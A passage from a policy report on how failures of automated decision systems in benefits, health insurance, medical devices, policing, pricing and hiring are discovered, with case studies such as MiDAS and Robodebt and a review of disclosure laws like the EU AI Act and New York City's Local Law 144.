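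The change in UnitedHealth's denial rate over time is more telling. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the allegation but doesn't prove it, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived along with its program. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents from 2017 onwards, which could help to separate the program's effect from that of the staff and procedures. The documents include records of how the program works and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it, but not the source code.

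The public data would probably not have shown that increase, because insurers report totals for each contract, not for each service. Suppose nursing-facility stays make up 2% of an insurer's requests, and the insurer starts denying 20% of them instead of 10%. Its overall denial rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas the rate for all insurers rose by 1.3 points between 2023 and 2024. The government is testing collecting figures for each service in 2026 and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. Analysts could then see a jump in denials for one service before anyone had alleged that AI was behind it.

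### Reports about medical devices

Medical device reports come closest to solving the problem of complainants not knowing about the AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that their devices may have caused. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

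The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists no field for AI, but it does list fields for a device's product code, identifier and marketing authorisation number. Researchers can match these against the FDA's published list of devices that contain AI. They can therefore link a nurse's report of a wrong reading to an AI device even if the nurse didn't know that a model produced the reading.

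*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices for 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this does not match its table, in which the top four product types account for 82%. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two most-reported products are unsafe. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people use each device.

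Many of the reports lacked basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts given for the second row imply 65% for AI devices, still well above 43%.) These gaps matter because a model that works well in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. If no report names the place, an investigator can't see when all the failures come from one hospital.

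Linking a report to an AI device also doesn't show that the AI was at fault. Both reports filed as deaths described deaths unrelated to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

Most AI medical devices have no reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked up 903 of them in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. It found 52 in MAUDE, and 826 appeared in neither source. Those 826 include 22 of the 43 devices that had been recalled. For these 22, either the company learned of the fault in some other way or the search missed the reports.

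A lack of reports could mean a device is safe, but it could also mean its users don't see its errors as something to report. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital program that sorts patients by urgency and does it badly. The doctors would probably ignore it, and no one would tell the manufacturer or the FDA.

The FDA is replacing the database. In March 2026 it launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and it planned to move the device reports there by the end of May.

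### A field for the system's name

Pooled complaints can reveal an AI failure that no complainant mentions, if people can see the harm and one system causes many similar cases. Refused loans, stopped benefits, denied care and wrong device readings all meet both conditions. But the records usually lack a way to tell which cases involve the same system.

Suppose that 20 lenders buy the same scoring model and that each normally gets ten complaints a month about refusals. A faulty update adds three more at each lender. The increase would not worry any of them, because the monthly number typically varies by about three by chance. Across all 20, though, there are 260 complaints instead of 200, and chance would typically account for a difference of only about 14. A regulator could notice the fault within a month if it knew which 20 lenders' complaints to combine. If it instead combined complaints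 from 4,000 companies that each normally got ten, the 60 extra would be too few to notice among about 40,000.

The CFPB's complaint data includes the lender's name but not the model's. The most useful addition would be a field for the name and version of any automated system that contributed to the decision. The company that used the system should fill it in, since the person complaining often can't. The CFPB already sends each complaint to the company, which could include this information in its reply. Medicare insurers could do the same for each denial and appeal. The version matters because a fault often begins with an update, and comparing complaints from before and after would help show whether the update caused it.

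Deployers would also have to report how many decisions each system had made. Otherwise a widely used model would look worse than a rarely used one simply because it had judged more people. Babic and colleagues had this problem with the glucose monitor.

The blanks in the device reports show the risk of relying on people to complete forms. It would be safer to copy the system's name automatically from the deployer's record of the decision, and to require "none" where no system was involved, so that an empty field could not be mistaken for a human decision. Even then, the field would be wrong for the benefits caseworker who secretly used a chatbot, because her office would enter "none" without knowing about it.

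The field also wouldn't help when the harm produces no complaints. The driver who pays €80 too much for insurance doesn't appear in any complaint file, so there are no reports to pool. Some medical failures are just as hard to see from single cases. Babic and colleagues describe a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No patient can show that their own result was wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with what the patients turned out to have.

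## How did hidden failures come to light?

In some well-known cases, someone eventually found the fault in a system that the people affected knew little about, by comparing enough results or reading enough complaints. The table covers six of these cases and, for contrast, England's 2020 A-level grades, where students knew in advance that an algorithm would set their grades.

| Case | System in use from | Harm began | System's role became known | Who established it | Time from first harm |
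|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan (unemployment fraud) | October 2013 | October 2013 | May 2015 | Lawyers and advocates | 19 months |
| Robodebt, Australia (welfare debts) | 2015 as a pilot, July 2016 online | 2015 or 2016 | December 2016 | Recipients, whistleblowers and reporters | 5 months from the online launch |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | 2013 or 2014 | July 2020 | Data protection authority | 6 to 7 years |
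| US health-risk score | 2013 or earlier | 2013 or earlier | October 2019 | University researchers | About 6 years or more |
| Wrongful arrest after a face match, Detroit | 2019 or earlier | January 2020 | January 2020 | A detective, by accident | About a day |
| Instacart price tests | Some time after a 2022 takeover | Unknown | December 2025 | Consumer groups | Up to about 3 years |
| A-level grades, England | August 2020 | 13 August 2020 | Before results day | The exams regulator, which announced it | None |

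MiDAS, Robodebt and the A-level formula followed fixed rules that people wrote. The Dutch risk model, the health-risk score and the face recognition software used machine learning, which derives rules from past data. Instacart markets its pricing software as AI but says it assigned shoppers to prices at random. On a strict definition, about half of these cases don't involve AI. They are still useful because a person accused of fraud can't tell from the letter which kind of program produced it.

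### Lawyers who saw the accusations pile up

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had cheated on their benefits. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS looked for mismatches between what employers and claimants had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. If no answer arrived within 10 days (14 for people who used paper), MiDAS found the claimant guilty of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds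 and wages.

Charette (2018) reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that lawyers and advocates for the unemployed noticed a huge rise in appeals against fraud findings and saw one accusation after another fail. When they looked for the reason, they discovered that MiDAS was making many of the accusations with no human involved. Two of them wrote to the US Department of Labor about it on 19 May 2015, according to the list of documents in Gerdes (2016), *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*.

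The agency could have seen the problem earlier in its own figures. The number of people it suspected of fraud had grown fivefold, and its income from fraud cases had risen from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency took this as a sign that the new system was catching fraud the old one had missed. The automation was also known within the government. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) mentions a state document that described MiDAS as designed to run without human intervention.

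Many claimants couldn't have worked any of this out, because they didn't know they had been accused. Gerdes writes that the agency usually posted its accusations to online accounts long after claimants had stopped receiving benefits and no longer had a reason to log in. Letters went to old addresses. One woman told the court that she learned of the fraud findings only in 2017, when she tried to claim again. By then the state had taken almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She conceded that she had reported a wrong amount, but said it was a mistake. A line about automation in the letter would have made no difference to someone in her position.

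The agency's files marked every step that MiDAS took automatically with the word "batch", whereas complaint records have no field for a system's name. An agency witness who reviewed this woman's file still concluded that a human examiner had made the findings, even though "batch" appeared next to each change of stage and the changes were only seconds apart.

Michigan also blamed the wrong cause at first, or at best only part of it. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* quotes the state's side as blaming employers for sending wrong information and insisting that "there's nothing wrong with the system".

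The later reviews help with a question that the Medicare Advantage figures left open, namely how many mistakes lie among the decisions that nobody appeals. Michigan Public (2016) reported the state auditor's finding that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal. A first review of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then went through the rest, including the cases of people who had never appealed:

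| How the finding was made | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both together | 62,784 | 70% |

If 92% of Michigan's appealed findings were wrong and 70% of all its findings were, then most of the unappealed ones must have been wrong too, unless about half or more of the accused appealed. Not appealing was generally not an admission of guilt. This shows that a low appeal rate can coexist with a very high error rate. It doesn't show that health insurers' unappealed denials are mostly wrong, because Michigan's system was unusually bad.

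The 44% also matters because the court found that staff who handled cases by hand followed the same rules as the program, so a good part of the fault lay in the rules. Someone who blamed only the computer would have missed this.

Michigan switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 according to the court, or in September according to Charette. The delay in finding out continued to cost people money. In July 2017 an appeals court threw out a claim for damages because the accused had missed the deadline for making it. (The state's Supreme Court later revived the case.)

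### Dutch parents and a risk model

In the Netherlands, the harm came to light years before the algorithm's part in it. The tax authority had accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over small paperwork errors, and made them repay everything they had received. As in Michigan, a lawyer was among the first to see a pattern, because many of her clients used the same childcare agency and had lost their benefits in the same way. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story from 2018. By the end of 2019, a government committee had recommended compensation and the junior minister responsible had resigned.

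The Dutch data protection authority did not publish its findings on the risk model until July 2020. The model scored applications, treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and officials then checked those with high scores by hand. Amnesty International later dated the model to 2013 and reported that these officials received no explanation of why it had picked out a particular family.

A parent who complained about an official was right that an official had made the decision, but her complaint couldn't explain why that official had opened her file and not her neighbour's. The harsh recovery rules explain how a small mistake could ruin a family, and the model helps to explain which families this happened to. It took at least six years for anyone to establish the model's role publicly.

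### Robodebt was public knowledge for three years

Robodebt was simpler than either of these. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

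Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. His annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore records A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight he was on benefits, and he has to prove that this is wrong. If he can't find payslips from several years ago, he owes the government money even though he reported his income correctly.

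The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains that officers used to ask the employer for payroll records. Officers could investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year. The online system, launched in July 2016, sent about 20,000 letters a week.

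At that rate, people noticed quickly. By December 2016 the press had named the scheme, the public was criticising it and the ombudsman's office was receiving a surge of complaints about debts. Australians could tell from the name that a machine was involved. In January 2017 the department paused the system to make improvements and the ombudsman opened an investigation.

Yet the scheme resumed and ran until November 2019. One reason is that people knew the process was automated but not how it worked. According to Meers and colleagues, the letters and website did not clearly explain that the system would average a person's income if they didn't enter it fortnight by fortnight, and even well-educated users had trouble working out what they were being asked to do.

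A second reason is that the ombudsman's investigation reached the wrong conclusion. In April 2017 the ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with the law, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman's office during its inquiry. It also found that another official had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. An ombudsman who depends on a department for documents can reach the wrong answer even when they know exactly which system to investigate.

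In March 2017, a month before the ombudsman's report, the tribunal member Terry Carney correctly ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous rulings at the tribunal's first level went the same way. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the official inquiry, accuses its predecessors of neither appealing against such rulings nor changing the policy. He is a political opponent, but the sequence of events is consistent with his account. A department can pay the few people who win and go on charging everyone else, provided the others don't hear about it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish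 first-level decisions with significant conclusions of law.

### Harms that the victims could not have noticed

Hospitals used a widely used American health-risk score to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients who weren't invited would usually not have heard of the programme, so they couldn't see what they had lost, unlike the unemployed people in Michigan and the parents in the Netherlands.

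Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. They had data from 2013 to 2015 on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care well, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Lower past spending therefore made Black patients appear healthier than they were. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

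Researchers found this harm because they had the scores, the records and a reason to compare them. Complaints could not have revealed it, because it was visible only by comparison.

Prices are a similar case, and the Instacart investigation comes closest to solving the problem of the driver who unknowingly pays €80 too much. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software firm Eversight in 2022. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), written with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, describes five tests in September 2025. Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 supplied complete and correct data.

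The volunteers saw different prices for 74% of the items, which none of them could have known from their own screen. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. The total for a whole basket varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of the volunteers saw the lowest total.

The investigators had a clue because Instacart assured retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Retailers that might buy the software could learn about the tests most easily.

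The investigation provides stronger evidence that prices differed than of how much the differences cost anyone. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that they could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of what Instacart estimates such a household spends. A family would lose that much only if it always saw a high price while another always saw a low one. Instacart says it assigned shoppers to groups at random by product category and location. If the groups changed often, a family's gains and losses would largely cancel out. The volunteers' age, income, race and sex didn't explain the prices they saw, which fits random assignment, though a sample of 193 would reveal only fairly large differences.

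The method also depends on everyone buying the same thing, such as a box of crackers. To repeat the test for insurance, the volunteers would have to invent drivers who differed in one detail and request quotes for them.

### A remark in a Detroit police station

The quickest discovery in the table happened by luck. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home for stealing watches. During questioning the next day, detectives showed him a picture of the thief, who was plainly someone else. Williams learned that face recognition software had picked him out only because one detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, he could reasonably have blamed a security contractor, who had also chosen his photograph from a set that police put together after the match.

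Even when people know that software was involved, they can disagree about how much of the blame it deserves. After a later Detroit case, in which officers arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and not the technology. That criticism was reasonable, since a match is only a lead and officers are supposed to check it. But the software also determined whom the officers investigated, as the Dutch model did.

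Other suspects may never learn how the police found them. If one of them has an alibi and goes free, his case will look like an ordinary mistake by a witness.

### Time to find a fault and time to stop it

Unnoticed use can delay only the first of these. For the cases where both can be dated, the split varies enormously:

| Case | Harm before the system's role was known | Further time until the practice stopped |
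|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 19 months | About 3 months |
| Robodebt, from the online launch | 5 months | 35 months |
| Instacart | Up to about 3 years | 13 days |
| A-level grades | None | 4 days |

In Michigan, 19 of the 22 months of delay passed before anyone had publicly shown what MiDAS was doing. If claimants and their lawyers had known from the first day, the delay could in principle have been up to 19 months shorter. In Australia, the same knowledge could have shortened the 40-month delay by at most 5 months. Counting from the 2015 pilot would make the Australian share larger, but few people received letters then. These are upper limits because people would still have needed time to gather cases.

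Instacart gave in fastest of the three once the facts became public. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* dates the findings to 9 December 2025 and the end of the price tests to 22 December. Between those dates, at least 12 members of Congress wrote letters and Reuters reported a federal investigation. Unlike people who depend on a benefits system, shoppers could also leave. The change was narrower than the headlines suggested, because the company still lets retailers and brands test different discounts on different customers.

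### Why the A-level grades lasted four days

When England cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, schools gave the exams regulator, Ofqual, a proposed grade for every student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's formula then fitted each ranking to the grades the school had achieved in earlier years. A strong student at a school with weak past results could therefore be marked one or more grades lower than her teachers had proposed. Ofqual had announced the approach months earlier.

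Results came out on Thursday 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students demonstrated in London and chanted against the algorithm. On Monday 17 August the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' grades wherever the teachers' were higher.

Ofqual's formula is the one case in the table that everybody knew about, but that awareness seems to have brought the failure to light only days or perhaps weeks sooner. If Ofqual had kept the formula secret, students would still have opened the same disappointing results on the same morning. Their teachers knew what grades they had proposed and would have seen within hours that somebody had changed them. By lunchtime thousands of schools would have been asking the regulator why, and the formula would probably have come out within days.

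If students had known about the formula but received their grades one at a time over a year, each would have had to appeal alone, with no way to tell whether her case was typical. The formula would probably have lasted much longer. People who received Robodebt letters were in a position closer to this one.

The students had other advantages too. Each could compare the algorithm's grade with the teacher's. They already knew one another and could organise by phone. University places depended on the results, so the government couldn't wait. Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme on 11 August, two days before the English results. A replacement was ready and cost almost nothing to adopt, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up money the Australian government had counted on. With so many differences between the cases, nobody can say precisely how much awareness contributed. I wouldn't conclude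 that it was worthless, because the word "algorithm" gave the protesters a common target from the first morning.

 

### What 43 disputes have in common

A wider set of cases points in the same direction. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of an organisation that built, used or governed an AI system. They found the cases in the AI Incident Database, earlier studies and the news, and reconstructed a timeline for each. Five factors recurred in the disputes that gained or lost momentum:

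- attribution and tangibility of harm, meaning that people can see the damage and trace it to someone's decision
- coalitions and public visibility
- what giving in would cost the organisation, and whether it has an alternative
- whether a court or regulator can enforce a result
- how the challengers define the problem

According to Pi and colleagues, attribution matters most at the beginning and enforcement once the challengers have won. Strength in one factor doesn't make up for weakness in another. Robodebt fits this pattern. By 2017 the harm was visible and people had traced it to the system, but no ruling had yet forced the government to stop.

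Four of the 43 disputes ended within the year they began. Besides the A-level grades, they concerned two chatbots and the formula that Stanford's hospital used to allocate its first COVID-19 vaccines, which gave only seven of the first 5,000 doses to its resident doctors. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could easily link it to a decision by a particular institution, and the institution had an easy alternative. People who use a chatbot generally know they are talking to software, so people knew about the system in at least three of the four disputes. They also knew about it in some of the disputes that failed, such as the campaign against face recognition cameras in São Paulo's metro. Knowing about a system may be close to necessary for a quick result, but it isn't enough.

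In the slowest example, Idaho used a formula to set budgets for disabled people's care and called it a trade secret, so people knew about the formula but couldn't examine it. Those affected argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets, an argument they could make without seeing the formula. They won a settlement in 2017, but the state had still not fully carried it out in 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

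Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, varied cases and identified the factors by reading the cases. Their study can suggest why some disputes move faster than others, but it can't measure how much each factor contributes. Every case also had to involve someone who had made a specific demand of a specific organisation, so the study excludes harms that nobody had noticed.

### The failures that nobody has found

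The same problem affects the seven cases in the table, which can include only failures that someone has discovered. This makes typical delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all hidden failures are discovered after 2 years and half after 20. Someone who studies only the first ten years will see just the early discoveries and conclude that the average delay is 2 years, when it is 11.

A fault that a company's own staff find and repair in a week rarely becomes a scandal, so the best-known cases may have lasted longer than most. This would skew the delays in the table in the other direction. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so averaging the delays would be meaningless.

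In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, people had lost money, and lawyers, ombudsmen and reporters could work from their complaints. The health-risk score and the grocery prices drew no such complaints, and those failures came to light only because a few outsiders decided to look and managed to get the data. Few people do that work, and a company can replace a model before any of them examines it. Failures that produce no complaints are therefore probably the most under-represented in any list of known cases.

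## Which laws require people to be told, and are they obeyed?

Students in England knew that a formula would help set their grades because the exams regulator had announced it. Lenders and employers seldom have a reason to announce that they use one, so legislators in Europe and the United States have started to require them to. Several of the requirements that matter most for embedded AI have not taken effect yet. Researchers have measured compliance most closely for New York City's rule on hiring software, and most of the employers they checked had published nothing.

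### What people must be told, and when

Laws can require that affected people be told any of four things: that they are dealing with AI, that content was made by AI, that AI helped make a decision about them, or why a decision went against them. The table groups the main laws by which of these they require.

| What the person learns | Law | Who must tell her, and when | Must the message say how to complain? | Position in December 2026 |
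|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is dealing with AI | EU AI Act, Article 50 | The developer, through the system's design, by the first interaction | No | In force since August 2026 |
| Content is AI-made | EU AI Act, Article 50 | The deployer of a deepfake, by the first exposure | No | In force since August 2026 |
| AI or an algorithm helped to decide about her | EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer (employers must tell workers before use) | No | Postponed to December 2027 |
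| | EU data protection law | The deployer, when it collects her data | Yes | In force since 2018, for fully automated decisions |
| | New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer, 10 business days before use | No | In force since July 2023 |
| | Illinois employment law | The employer, at a time not yet fixed | Not settled | In force since January 2026, without detailed rules |
| | Connecticut, SB5 | The employer, in writing | Only the deployer's contact details | Starts in October 2027 |
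| | California privacy rules | The business, before use | How to opt out or appeal | Due in January 2027 |
| | New York State pricing law | The seller, beside the price | No | In force since November 2025 |
| Why the decision went against her | US credit law | The lender, within 30 days of a full application | Yes | In force since the 1970s |
| | EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, if she asks | No | Unclear |

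Only two of these laws require the deployer to tell people that they have a right to complain to an authority, or which authority they can complain to. Both are older than the recent wave of AI legislation.

### Europe started with chatbots and deepfakes

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of image, sound, video and text generators must add machine-readable marks to the output, and deployers must label deepfakes. The authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Developers whose generators were already on the market had a few more months to add the marks.

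Article 50 mostly covers the kinds of AI that people already notice. In the Consumer Reports survey, far more Americans said they had encountered a financial company's chatbot than an automated credit decision. One part of the article could reveal hidden uses, because it requires deployers to tell people about systems that read their emotions or sort them by physical traits, such as a shop camera that guesses customers' ages.

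Article 26, which matters more for unnoticed use, requires deployers to tell people when a "high-risk" system makes or helps make decisions about them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that members had approved changes meant to simplify the law. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that the resulting regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 26 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so the delay appears to cover it.

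It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It gives a person the right to ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected her, and what the main elements of the decision were. The article is in a separate chapter on remedies, which suggests that it has applied since August, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a deployer could plausibly refuse a request. Even if the right already applies, a person has to suspect that a system was involved before she would use it, and she may not suspect this until deployers have to send the notices in Article 26.

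Europeans still have rights under data protection law, which Finland's data protection ombudsman applied to Svea Ekonomi. If a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, the deployer must tell them so, give them meaningful information about the logic, and mention their right to complain to a data protection authority. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Schufa that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A job applicant is in a weaker position if a program ranks her near the bottom and a recruiter who reads only the top ten applications rejects her. The employer can argue that a person made the decision, and the AI Act probably won't require the employer to mention the program until December 2027.

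### American lenders must give reasons but need not mention AI

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses an applicant must tell her within 30 days of receiving her complete application, and must either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The notice must also name the federal agency that supervises the lender. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, a second law requires the lender to disclose the score and who supplied it.

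An American who is refused credit therefore learns more than the Finnish applicant did at first. She knows she has a right to reasons and where to complain, and often which company scored her. She may not learn that the lender's own model was involved, because the lender must give its reasons but not its method. The reasons can also be very short. According to the official commentary on the rule, a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against her. She still couldn't compare her treatment with that of other applicants.

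These duties apply to every refusal, whether it came from a clerk, a points formula or a neural network, so lenders can't escape them by arguing that their software isn't AI. That argument has been a problem for laws that apply only to AI.

### A sentence next to the price

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act deals with a harm that people can't see. A seller that uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a retail trade group's argument that the required notice violated free speech. The state's attorney general enforces the law, but the notice doesn't mention her office.

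This notice says nearly everything the driver who pays €80 too much would need to know, since it mentions personal data as well as an algorithm. But the law exempts insurers, so a driver in New York wouldn't see the notice on her insurance renewal. The law might not have covered Instacart's price tests either, because the company says it assigned shoppers to prices at random, which doesn't use their personal data.

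### Four states and four kinds of notice

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers violate civil rights law if they use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions without notifying employees, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law leaves the timing, content and delivery of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. The department's draft rules would have required much more than a statement that AI is in use, but it had postponed them by June, so for now an employer could argue that one line in a staff handbook is enough.

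Connecticut's notice, required from October 2027, will contain more. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, employers must state the tool's purpose and trade name, the personal data it analyses, where the data came from, and how to contact the deployer. The trade name could be especially useful because, like a field for the system's name in complaint files, it would let applicants or their lawyers see that the same program was involved in rejections by several employers. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that requirement.

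California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make employers keep data from automated decisions for four years. This helps investigators but doesn't inform applicants. Under the state's privacy regulations, which apply from January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgment in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and some other matters must explain this beforehand and offer a way to opt out or, in some cases, to appeal to a person. These requirements don't apply where staff actually review the output and can change the decision.

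Colorado passed the most complete of these laws in 2024. It would have given people notice before an important decision. If the decision went against them, they would have been told the main reasons and what part AI had played, and they could have corrected their data and appealed. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it until the end of June 2026 to give themselves another session to rewrite it. Applicants today may therefore not have the protections in the 2024 text.

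### Government registers depend on agencies reporting themselves

Some governments publish a register of their algorithms instead of, or as well as, notifying each person affected. A benefits claimant has to know that the register exists before she can check it. Lawyers, reporters and researchers are more likely to use it, and a single register is more convenient for them than thousands of letters.

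The United Kingdom has a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, and since February 2024 government policy has required central departments to publish a completed form for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in early 2025 that only 33 had been published. Nobody outside government could say how many there should have been. A department that has published none may have no such tool, may consider its tool too minor or too sensitive to list, or may not have filled in the form.

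New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under another law, Local Law 35. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare what they use, and quotes a spokesperson who said the March 2026 list had a record number of tools. As with the rising count of AI incidents, the record could reflect more tools or more complete reporting. Agencies can't list tools they don't know about, such as the chatbot the caseworker used secretly. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026).

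### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

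The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

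The notice must also tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process. Employers do not have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. For most people who object, the only alternative is not to apply.

### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find these audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for those of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

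| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students often gave up, after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Some employers had put the information in the website footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among privacy and diversity statements. A few documents that looked like notices said the company did not use such tools. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, published by one of the organisations behind the study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices.

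The count of 13 notices is probably too low. The law lets employers send the notice by email or post, and the students could not have received those notices because they did not apply for any jobs. They also searched only four months after enforcement began, and employers that hire Cornell graduates may differ from restaurants and warehouses.

A later, much longer search found more audits but not many more employers. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months and found 44 reports published up to early November 2024, covering 116 audits. No central collection of the audits existed, and employers sometimes replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though this software does not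 always rank or score applicants.

### Why silence proves nothing

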